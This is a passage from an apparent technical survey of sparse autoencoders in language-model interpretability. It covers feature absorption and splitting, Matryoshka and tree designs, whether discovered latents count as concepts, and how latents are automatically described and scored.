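Many features responded to the same thing in several languages, and some responded to pictures, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. One feature fired on code that adds two numbers. It also fired on a function that called an adding function, but not when the function called a multiplying one instead. The researchers picked such examples for their clarity, so they show what a dictionary can contain, not what is typical. A random sample is better evidence of whether the method finds features that individual neurons don't already represent. For 82% of sampled features in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers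 had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

A sparse autoencoder's size determines which concepts get their own latent. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, comparing how often each concept appears in text with whether it had a latent. A concept was more likely than not to have one if its frequency was above roughly one over the number of living latents. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs about a billion living latents. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for large non-capital cities and for New York state would together identify New York City.

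Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from one layer of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. When they replaced the activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

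Researchers outside the companies cannot run Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 with these dictionaries attached, so they depend on open ones. Gao and colleagues released dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, and Shu and colleagues list later work by Google DeepMind on Gemma 2 and by another group on Llama 3.1. Much of the research published in 2026 still uses small models. The studies of improved designs below used GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019, and Gemma 2 2B.

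### What the objective leaves out

Neither part of the loss measures whether features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, an infinitely large dictionary with a latent at every point of activation space. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, the smallest possible count, but it would be a lookup table that explained nothing. Real dictionaries are finite, and they do produce features that people can recognise. Still, a lower loss is only indirect evidence of better features. Templeton and colleagues used it to choose their training settings but acknowledged that they had no gold standard for judging feature quality.

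Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, think the more basic problem is that no accepted theory connects activations to human concepts. In the theory they propose, if hidden concepts generate text, and a passage nearly determines which concepts apply, an activation is approximately a mixture of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities. A concept that is certainly present has probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so a penalty that pushes the logarithms towards zero would favour certainty that concepts are present. They therefore apply the sparsity penalty to the probabilities instead. The result depends on treating human concepts as the variables that generate text, a convenient assumption that is hard to check.

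### How a general feature loses its special cases

Some distortions arise from counting active features. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for female names and one for the name "Lily". Suppose the model represents "female name" as (1, 0) and what is specific to "Lily" as (0, 1). The activation for "Mary" is then (1, 0), ignoring anything specific to Mary, and the activation for "Lily" is (1, 1).

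A dictionary that matches the model has one latent for each direction. "Mary" activates one latent and "Lily" activates both. Now change the "Lily" latent so that it writes along (1, 1), and let the general latent stay silent on "Lily". The reconstruction is still perfect, but the count has fallen:

| Dictionary | Active on "Mary" | Active on "Lily" | Average if one name in ten is "Lily" |
|---|---|---|---|
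| Directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The L1 penalty also favors the combined latent. On "Lily", the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for the two separate latents and about 1.41, the length of (1, 1), for the combined latent. The encoder can also produce the gap in the general latent. With the weights (1, −1), that latent gives 1 for "Mary" and 0 for "Lily".

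This is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. The latent that seems to represent female names does not fire on "Lily". The gap is easy to miss because every text on which the latent fires still contains a female name. Similarly, a latent for medical diagnosis could fail to fire on cancer diagnoses if the dictionary also had a latent for cancer, and a researcher who read only the texts that activate the diagnosis latent most strongly would not notice. According to Costa and Tolooshams, work by Dorrell in 2026 derives both absorption and feature splitting from the conditions that an optimal L1 dictionary must satisfy. More training or data is therefore unlikely to remove them.

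### Splitting and merging

If the dictionary has enough latents for every female name to have its own, separate latents for "Mary", "Lily" and the rest replace the general latent for female names. One latent activates per name in either case, but the general latent misses what is specific to each name. The separate latents leave no error, so the loss is lower.

Bricken and colleagues observed this splitting as they enlarged their dictionaries. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. Of the three, one responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled them until they noticed that it responded to base64 that decodes to ordinary text. Splitting can be inconvenient, but it can also be informative, as it was here, because researchers would probably not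 have thought to collect labelled examples of that kind of base64.

Their explanation is that the model has clusters of closely related features, and a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one latent. On this view, a larger dictionary shows the same features in finer detail, and its size matters less than it seems. The evidence only partly supports this. Larger dictionaries also contain new material, such as a group of earthquake features that Templeton and colleagues found in their two larger dictionaries but not in the corresponding part of the smallest. Bricken and colleagues also saw features merge as well as split between sizes, so the small dictionary is not simply a coarser version of the large one. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) point out a practical problem with splitting. A dictionary may end up with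 separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the model uses the general category.

Properties that often occur together can also merge into one latent. With three colours and three shapes, separate latents take six places in the dictionary and a red triangle activates two of them, while latents for every combination take nine places and a red triangle activates only one. With ten colours and ten shapes, the numbers of places are 20 and 100. Merging therefore uses up a dictionary quickly and is most useful for common combinations, though a larger dictionary has room for more of them. Someone who found a "red triangle" latent might conclude that the model treats red triangles as a basic unit, when it may represent red and triangle separately.

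### Dictionaries that protect general features

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, change the loss so that absorption no longer comes free. They put the latents in a fixed order and require several reconstructions, each from only the first m latents:

L = ‖h − ĥ_{m₁}‖² + ‖h − ĥ_{m₂}‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ_{m_n}‖²

A sparsity rule such as BatchTopK still limits how many latents are active. Suppose the smallest group contains the latent for female names, and the "Lily" latent is in a later group. On "Lily", the small group reconstructs (1, 0) if the general latent fires, with a squared error of 1, and (0, 0) if it doesn't, with an error of 2. The full dictionary has no error either way. Leaving the general latent off still means one fewer active latent, but it now adds 1 to the squared error. This discourages absorption only when the two latents are in different groups.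 If they are in the same group, every reconstruction includes both or neither, and absorption again adds no error.

Cao and colleagues designed tree autoencoders, which assign latents to parents and let a child fire only when its parent does. A "Lily" latent assigned to "female names" therefore cannot fire in place of the parent. But latents that fire together don't always make a sensible parent and child. In one case, a latent for times of day and days of the week was weakly active wherever another latent fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", so the usual test would have classed the party latent as a child of the time latent. Their loss therefore also requires a parent and child to reconstruct the activation jointly. During training, they periodically move dead child latents to parents that need more children.

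On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents and averages of 32 to 80 active per token, Cao and colleagues found that both designs had less splitting and absorption than TopK at every sparsity level, and much less merging. Their tree reconstructed activations better than the Matryoshka and TopK versions. It also had many more parent–child pairs that passed their test of shared meaning, but the test measures a property that the tree's loss was designed to produce. The tree had more dead latents than the others.

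They also tested matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It gave the best reconstruction but did worse than TopK on both splitting and absorption. This is evidence against using reconstruction to measure whether a dictionary has found the right features.

Matryoshka autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B had similar results on SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders. Martin-Linares and Ling summarise these results as competitive reconstruction with substantially less absorption, splitting and merging. They add that the latents can still be redundant or merged, and that the features vary between training runs. To find the stable ones, they repeatedly trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with about 65,000 latents. After each round, they selected the smallest set of latents from the innermost group that accounted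 for 90% of that group's estimated effect on the model's predictions. They carried only those latents' encoder weights into the next round and reinitialised everything else. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two.

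## Whether a discovered feature counts as a concept

In a supervised method, a concept is a property that people can use to sort examples, and someone has to state it in words before anyone can collect those examples. A sparse autoencoder produces its latents before anyone describes them, and it is debatable whether they count as concepts. Peng and colleagues distinguish features, which are numbers, from concepts, which are properties that people state. For example, a latent's value of 2.5 on some token is a feature, and "medical" is a concept that someone proposes to explain that value.

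Philosophers also disagree about what a concept is. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) contrast two positions. On the Platonic view, a concept is an abstract thing that would exist even if nothing fell under it, while on the class nominalist view, it is the set of things it applies to. They adopt class nominalism because researchers interpret latents by looking at the examples that activate them. Human concepts and latents can then both be treated as sets of inputs and compared. The drawback is that two properties with the same instances count as one concept. If doctors wrote exactly the texts that contain a diagnosis in some collection, researchers comparing sets within that collection cannot distinguish "contains a diagnosis" from "written by a doctor".

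Matching sets is only one of five requirements that one might place on a concept:

1. People can state it.
2. The feature fires on all of its instances and on nothing else.
3. The model uses it.
4. It reappears in other training runs and in dictionaries of other sizes.
5. It combines with other concepts predictably.

### Stating what a feature stands for

Many latents have descriptions that anyone could use to sort texts. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) lists a random sample of 25 latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, with descriptions such as "references to roofs or roofing materials". Other descriptions are harder to recognise as a single property, such as "negative values associated with companies or medical interventions".

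A feature with a clear description may still not be a concept. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a Claude 3 Sonnet feature that is active when the model is being sycophantic. Someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may correspond to a disposition of the model rather than a concept. A feature for unsafe code may be closer to the proposition "this code is unsafe". Others might correspond to attitudes, such as uncertainty. Chalmers therefore uses "feature" as the neutral word and holds that only some features are concepts in the philosopher's sense.

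A list of active concepts is not enough to determine what a model is planning. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or a supposition made for the sake of argument.

A feature can also lack a description because people have no word for it. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim that machines have concepts that cannot be named with human vocabulary. A missing description may also be temporary, since a base64 latent puzzled Bricken and colleagues only until they decoded the texts that activated it. The lack of a description is therefore weak evidence that a latent is not a concept, because whether people can describe a latent depends partly on what they have thought to look for.

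### Firing on every instance and nothing else

Zhang and colleagues say a latent detects a concept if it fires on every instance of the concept, even if it also fires on other things. It separates the concept if it fires on every instance and on nothing else in the data. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can separate a concept only if some flat boundary has all the instances on one side and everything else on the other.

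Several latents together can identify a concept that no single latent can. In the earlier example, zebras are at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), and no single latent separates the striped animals from the others. Suppose one latent computes ReLU(1 − a + b) and another computes ReLU(1 + a − b), where a and b are the two numbers in the activation. The first fires on zebras, tigers and cows, and the second fires on zebras, tigers and lions. Only the striped animals activate both. Someone who inspected either latent alone would see an odd mixture of animals and might dismiss the latent, although it supplies half of a correct test for stripes.

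Zhang and colleagues looked for latents that exactly matched a concept, using 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 168,964 tokens. The concepts were spellings, such as "begins with b". For each letter, they chose the latent that fired on the fewest tokens overall while still firing on 70% of the tokens with that initial. The chosen latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of the autoencoder-letter pairs. Most of the latents fired too widely. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", which suggests something like "has a b near the start". A more careful rule for this latent had an F1 score of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. F1 is high only if a rule finds most of the instances and makes few false matches.

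Several latents can also match one concept, and one latent can match several concepts. Finding the latent that matches a human concept, and then the human concept that best fits that latent, should lead back to the original concept. This happened for 0.3% of the concepts. The latents also often failed to preserve relations between concepts. Every word that begins with "st" also begins with "s", so the latent for "st" should fire on a subset of the tokens that activate the latent for "s". Of 58,104 pairs of this kind, 0.8% kept this strict subset relation. In 39% of the pairs, the same latent matched both concepts.

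Spelling is a harsh test because the model receives whole tokens rather than letters, so the 5% figure is a poor guide to how well latents match concepts like medical diagnosis. In the same paper's tests on embeddings of pictures and restaurant reviews, requiring five latents to fire together raised F1 for pictures of tench, a fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. Requiring three raised F1 for sentences from one-star reviews only from 0.541 to 0.590. Requiring latents to fire together can only narrow the set of matches. If a concept has split into separate latents for its special cases, a text needs to count when any of them fires, and the experiments did not include this.

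### Whether the model uses it

The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations, so a feature may capture variation that no later layer uses. The best-known evidence of use comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, which kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers amplified one feature. Grindrod notes that noticeable results require activating a feature more strongly than normal, and that steering often breaks the model. The experiment therefore shows that later layers respond to the feature when it is extremely strong, but not that they rely on it in ordinary text.

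Tracing a prediction through features at their normal strength is better evidence. Grindrod describes work from 2025 that used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace how a model responded to a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for capitals and states were active, then one for Texas, and these features made the model more likely to predict "Austin".

A model can use a feature that has been given the wrong label. Chalmers observes that other bridges can also activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature, so the model may be using a broader property than the label suggests. Intervening on the direction would work whether the feature represents that broader property or only the Golden Gate Bridge.

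### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (ICLR 2026) found that sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn different features. The language model is the same in every run, so the differences must come from the autoencoder's training. If latents were the model's own concepts, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find them again. Rocchi and colleagues call the underlying problem non-identifiability, because many dictionaries fit the activations and reconstruction error doesn't determine which one to prefer.

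A latent that appears in only one run may still be meaningful. Rare concepts often get no latent of their own, so two runs could capture different ones. In that case, pooling the runs would produce a longer list of real concepts. Alternatively, the runs may divide the same information in different ways, and pooling them would produce overlapping descriptions. To tell these cases apart, one has to check whether a latent from one dictionary adds information that the other lacks. Researchers have developed such a check, though they used it to compare dictionaries of different sizes.

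### Larger dictionaries and basic units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether dictionaries approach a canonical set of units as they grow, one that is unique, complete and atomic (its units have no smaller parts). They test this by inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method called stitching. If a latent improves the reconstruction, it is novel, because it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the combined dictionary represents the same information twice, and the latent can instead replace the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

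"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper uses the cosine similarity between latents' directions as a shortcut (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). A GPT-2 latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary are novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest matches in the smallest dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher.

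Smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but a large enough one might still contain every basic unit. To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 latent directions in one GPT-2 dictionary. This meta-autoencoder reconstructed each direction from an average of four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

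The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Some units in a large dictionary are thus combinations of units from a smaller one, like the "red triangle" latents described earlier. Making the dictionary larger adds missing information but also combines information that was previously separate, so one cannot expect any size to give both completeness and atomic units.

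The decomposition is only partial, because the meta-autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Whatever is specific to Einstein may be in the other 45%. The meta-autoencoder also has a sparsity limit, so there is no more reason to consider its units basic. It broke the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, and the last seems more like an association than a part. Grindrod declines to rely on the paper's conclusion, arguing that it concerns just two autoencoders. But the stitching experiment covered ten, though the published decomposition is of one dictionary. Neither experiment included dictionaries with millions of latents. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

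### Concepts that lie along a curve

Researchers who search for basic units assume that each concept has its own direction. But some concepts have a range of values, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the activations for these values can lie on curves or curved surfaces, known as manifolds. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a loop, and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface organised by hue and lightness. The model also appears to use these shapes. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

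An autoencoder could represent a loop compactly with a small, fixed group of latents whose directions span the space the loop lies in. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on this layer, with 64 to 256 active latents per token, and found that none did this. Reconstructing a curve took many more latents than its dimensions required, and individual latents covered short, overlapping stretches of it. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the final digit and so fired on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

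Such a dictionary represents the year with a group of latents, so someone looking for a single "year" latent would find none and might wrongly conclude that the autoencoder had missed the concept. Bhalla and colleagues recovered some groups, including ones for temperature, colour and political bias, by modelling which latents fire together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each fires overall. Comparing the latents' directions did not reveal the groups, because neighbouring stretches of a curve can have quite different directions. The researchers regard the procedure as a workaround, since many latents respond to several things at once and blur the groups.

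Curves could also explain the disagreement between seeds. Suppose hue forms a circle, all hues are equally common, and an autoencoder has six latents to cover it. One run might centre them on red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, while another might centre them on the hues halfway between these, such as orange. Both dictionaries would have the same reconstruction error and sparsity, but a researcher who matched latents one by one would find no exact counterparts. This explanation works only for concepts with a range of values, so it would not account for a "make sure" latent that appeared in one run but not in another.

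### Adding an adjective

A yellow shovel is still a shovel. If latents combined like items in a bag, adding "yellow" to a sentence about a shovel would activate some new latents and leave the old ones on. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 sequences of phrases. Each started from a sentence of the form "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives before the noun. They recorded the active latents on the noun itself and calculated how many disappeared:

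share lost = (latents active without the adjectives but silent with them) / (latents active without them)

The share was typically between 20% and 60%, and it rose with the number of adjectives. The main results are for Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, but the trends were similar in models with up to 27 billion parameters. In synthetic data built from known directions, by contrast, sufficiently wide autoencoders did behave like a bag of features.

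Matryoshka autoencoders, which reduce feature absorption, showed much the same pattern, so absorption probably doesn't fully explain the lost latents. It could still contribute if, for example, a latent for yellow tools suppressed a more general one. Some of the lost information had been present earlier in the model. When the researchers applied the same autoencoder to earlier layers, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers were active in at least one of them.

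Some of the loss may be correct behaviour. A latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should be active on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" and inactive in "This is a yellow shovel". The measure counts this as a loss even though the information about the shovel is still there. Only the loss of latents that concern shovels would count against the bag-of-features picture, and the overall share of lost latents does not distinguish these from others. TopK autoencoders cannot pass the test regardless, because each newly active latent has to displace an old one.

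Bolik and colleagues compared sets of active latents with human judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. For each category, they ranked the members by how many latents they shared with the category's name. In most categories, this ranking barely correlated with the human one. This is only weak evidence against autoencoders, because earlier work found that the model's own activations also match human typicality poorly. On the easier task of sorting words into categories, the latents did slightly worse than the activations they came from.

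### What features suggest about meaning

If activations for words are sums of features, the meanings of words might be too. Grindrod calls this view feature composition. For example, the meaning of "king" might consist of masculine, royal and leader in various amounts. The rival view, holism, is that a word has its meaning through its relations to other words. Language models seem to support holism, because they place words with similar meanings near one another. But the existence of features suggests that these words are close together because they share parts.

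Grindrod replies that successful reconstruction does not show that the parts are parts of the meaning. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten vertical strips, many strips would be identical and many words could be rebuilt from a shared stock, but the strips would reveal nothing about what the words mean. The analogy does not rule out features as parts of meaning, because many latents have a describable meaning, unlike strips of paper. Grindrod accepts that such latents are evidence for the composition view.

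The features themselves give less support to the idea that they are basic meanings. Grindrod looked at the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, using the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues made for their one-layer model. The four latents that contributed noticeably responded to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that predict "me" or "myself", and to verbs involving the body. The first already contains most of the meaning of "growing", and the others describe its form and context. Grindrod hand-picked this example because so few latents were active. Leask and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries contain more combined units, which moves them further from basic meanings.

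Grindrod concludes that features and words belong in one network of similarities, with neither built from the other. This requires features to be countable, but there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod answers that most directions in between mean nothing. For example, nobody expects a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning". The curves that Bhalla and colleagues found complicate this answer, because the point halfway between two temperatures represents another temperature, and the model's output changes smoothly along the way. Grindrod allows that some meanings are continuous, so the network could still account for concepts such as salt and shovels, but temperature and colour would need a different treatment.

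### Measuring overlap with concept cones

The requirements so far treat a discovered feature in isolation. Rocchi and colleagues compare whole dictionaries with a set of human concepts, using the geometry that both kinds of method share. A dictionary can produce only sums of its directions in amounts of zero or more. The set of all such sums is its concept cone:

cone(D) = {α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_m d_m, with every α ≥ 0}

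The rows of weights that a concept bottleneck model uses to score its concepts define a cone in the same way. If a supervised direction lies inside the autoencoder's cone, the discovered features can reproduce it. Suppose the autoencoder has only the directions (1, 0) for medicine and (0, 1) for French. A supervised direction of (0.8, 0.6) lies inside the cone because it equals 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. A direction of (1, −1) lies outside because it would need a negative amount of French.

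Rocchi and colleagues do not expect the two cones to coincide, because an autoencoder should also find things that nobody labelled. They treat the labelled concepts as a partial reference, which a good dictionary should be able to reproduce from a few of its latents. The restriction to a few latents is essential because lying inside the cone does not show that a direction is meaningful. The four-latent dictionary from the previous section, for example, also contains (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so its cone is the entire plane and includes meaningless directions. Their measures therefore include how much of the supervised set the latents can recover, how many latents this takes and whether the two sets of concepts are active on the same inputs. In their tests on image models, agreement was best at an intermediate level of sparsity.

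The supervised method can also cause a poor match. In the earlier example with two-number activations, an ideal dictionary would have the directions (1, 0) for diagnosis and (1, 1) for text length. The linear classifier's direction, (1, −1)/√2, lies outside this dictionary's cone, while the difference of means, (2, 0), lies inside it. The rows of a concept bottleneck are classifier weights, so some of the disagreement between the cones may arise because detecting a concept and writing it into the activations can use different directions.

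### Supervised vectors under the same requirements

Supervised concept vectors meet the first requirement because someone stated the concept in advance. The vector can still represent something else, as with the "CEO" direction that picked out pinstripes. Whether a vector covers all of the concept's instances and nothing else depends on the labels and the shape of the concept. No single boundary separates the striped animals in the example above, regardless of the method used. Chalmers adds that labels require knowledge of the truth, which is easy to obtain for a board game or a miniature world but much harder in realistic cases. There may be no independent information for labeling a model's goals.

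A supervised vector, like a latent, may capture information that the model doesn't use, and researchers can test for use by changing the model's activations and observing its behaviour. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Their probes could read the colour of the tile on a given square from the network's activations. When the researchers changed an activation so that the probe read white instead of black, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the information than the probe's accuracy alone, but most probes are never tested this way.

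Supervised vectors are more repeatable, at least across random seeds. A logistic probe with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so two runs on the same examples give the same vector. But changing the examples or the fitting method can change the vector considerably. In the two-number example, a classifier and a difference of means gave directions 45 degrees apart. Curved concepts are also a problem for supervised vectors. No single direction can put the days of the week in order around a loop, because Sunday has to be next to both Saturday and Monday.

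Predictable combination is the hardest requirement for both kinds of method. Probes for "Greg" and "Italy" can both fire on a text that says Greg lives in Peru and Ana lives in Italy, but their scores don't show who lives where. Chalmers describes a partial solution by Feng and colleagues (2024), who use one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name and country the model has bound together. They then combine the results into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Their method works only for types of concept they chose in advance. Chalmers suggests that sparse autoencoders might supply the concepts for a similar method, with binding probes to connect them.

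## How discovered features are given names

People need a description of a latent before they can do much with it. A dictionary can have millions of latents, so researchers have language models write the descriptions. This method, called automated interpretation, began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 with texts on which a neuron fired strongly, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and had it write a short description. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and some text, and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

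OpenAI generated and scored descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. It reported that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Polysemantic neurons probably account for some of the low scores, since no short description fits a neuron that fires on both citations and Korean text. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that descriptions of sparse-autoencoder latents scored significantly higher than descriptions of neurons.

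### Choosing the texts

Paulo and colleagues built an open pipeline for describing latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 10 million tokens through the model being studied and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they showed 40 passages of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, which wrote a brief description. They marked the tokens that activated the latent and listed the strength of each activation. They estimate that describing a million latents this way would cost $200. They expect the method to work poorly for latents that respond to something spread over a longer stretch of text.

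The 40 passages can come from a latent's strongest activations or from its whole range, and the choice can change the description. For one latent, the passages that activated it most strongly led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range led to a broader description that covered buffers, zones and cushions but also "buff" and the television character Buffy. A language model using the broader description could tell passages that activated the latent from other passages with 93% accuracy, compared with 74% for the first description, so the latent apparently responds partly to spelling.

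Including weak activations can also make an explanation worse. For another latent, the explanation based on the strongest passages was "descriptions of food", often with leftovers, and it was 89% accurate. The explanation based on passages from the whole range was a vague statement about prepositions, articles and words for quantity, and it was 54% accurate, barely better than guessing. On average, though, sampling from the whole range gave better scores.

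### Testing a description on other texts

The original score requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, add that a high score may reflect the predicting model's skill at guessing patterns rather than the quality of the description. Paulo and colleagues simplified the task by asking only whether a latent fires, not how strongly, because a latent is inactive on nearly all text.

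In the detection test, a scoring model reads the description and a few passages, and classifies each passage as fitting the description or not. In the fuzzing test, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scoring model predicts whether these are the tokens that activate the latent. With 100 passages per latent, either test costs about $600 to $700 per 100,000 latents, while the cheapest version of the original score costs $3,600. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of 81 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the original score and 0.59 for detection. The median description scored about 75% on both tests, where guessing gives 50% because half the passages activate the latent.

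A latent can score well on one test and badly on the other. One latent, described as "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 90% on fuzzing but 43% on detection. It fires on "is needed" in a sentence that begins "This is needed because". The scoring model could match the description to those words when they were marked, but it could not predict from unmarked text which passages would activate the latent, because linking verbs are so common in English. The description identifies the right kind of token but not enough of the context in which the latent fires.

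### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

An accuracy score doesn't show which kind of mistake a description makes. Two other measures do:

precision = (passages that fit the description and activate the latent) / (passages that fit the description)

recall = (passages that fit the description and activate the latent) / (passages that activate the latent)

Suppose a latent responds to medical diagnoses and activates on 100 of 10,000 held-out passages. The table compares three possible descriptions of the latent. Its last column gives each description's expected accuracy on a balanced test of the 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 random ones that don't.

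| Description | Passages that fit | Of these, activate the latent | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer diagnoses | 42 | 40 | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| Medical diagnoses | 104 | 92 | 88% | 92% | 96% |
| Texts about medicine | 400 | 98 | 24.5% | 98% | 97% |

The label "cancer diagnoses" is too narrow. Its precision is high because nearly every passage that fits it activates the latent, but its recall is low because 60 passages that activate the latent don't fit. If 19 of the latent's 20 strongest activations came from cancer diagnoses, a test on those 20 alone would give a recall of 95% and hide the problem. In practice, Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the passages that activated a latent most strongly were better at excluding texts that did not activate it, but missed more of the weaker activations.

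The description "Texts about medicine" is too broad, but it gets the highest score on the balanced test. Few random passages concern medicine, so the test contains only about three that this description would misclassify. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages cannot show whether a latent fires on a word in general or only in a particular context, and they suggest testing with passages that activate similar latents. Closely related negative examples help probes for the same reason.

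*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies a stricter standard to the GPT-2 descriptions, requiring a neuron to fire on every text that refers to the concept and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest GPT-4 confidence had high error rates.

### What a feature promotes

Even a perfect account of when a latent fires leaves out what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The same texts would trigger the neuron in both cases.

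For some latents, the effect is easier to describe than the trigger. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although its triggering texts have no simple description. To score descriptions of effects, they have the model write text with and without an intervention on the latent, and calculate

score = average of [log p(description | text with the intervention) − log p(description | ordinary text)]

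A scoring model reads the text and assigns a probability to the description. The score is the difference in the log of this probability with and without the intervention. If the intervention makes the description four times as probable, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. A very strong intervention can make a model produce the same few words whatever the prompt, which is easy to describe. The comparison therefore uses interventions that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount.

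In the layer tested, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some latents that seem meaningless judging by the texts that trigger them may therefore have a clear effect, but the relationship was too weak to predict which ones.

### Reading a name from the weights

Both approaches so far involve running the model on text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, work from the weights alone. Every token t in the vocabulary has an embedding eₜ, the vector that enters the model, and an unembedding uₜ, the weights that turn the final activation into that token's score. Leaving out a normalisation step, they calculate

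input match = wᵢ·eₜ and output match = dᵢ·uₜ

where wᵢ holds the latent's encoder weights and dᵢ is the direction it writes. In the earlier two-number dictionary, the medicine latent writes (1, 0). If the unembedding is (2, 0.5) for "patient" and (0.1, 2) for "bonjour", each unit of activity adds 2 to the score for "patient" and only 0.1 to the score for "bonjour". In Gemma 2 9B, the ten best output matches for one latent include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". For another they include "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust", so naming it "trust" would suggest an attitude when the latent seems to concern a topic.

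Liu and Deng classify a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and in embedding and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. By this rule, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models are semantic on the output side. This is a poor estimate of how many latents have a meaning, because Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one layer, and the spelling requirement could exclude a latent for diagnosis whose top tokens were "tumour", "biopsy" and "prognosis".

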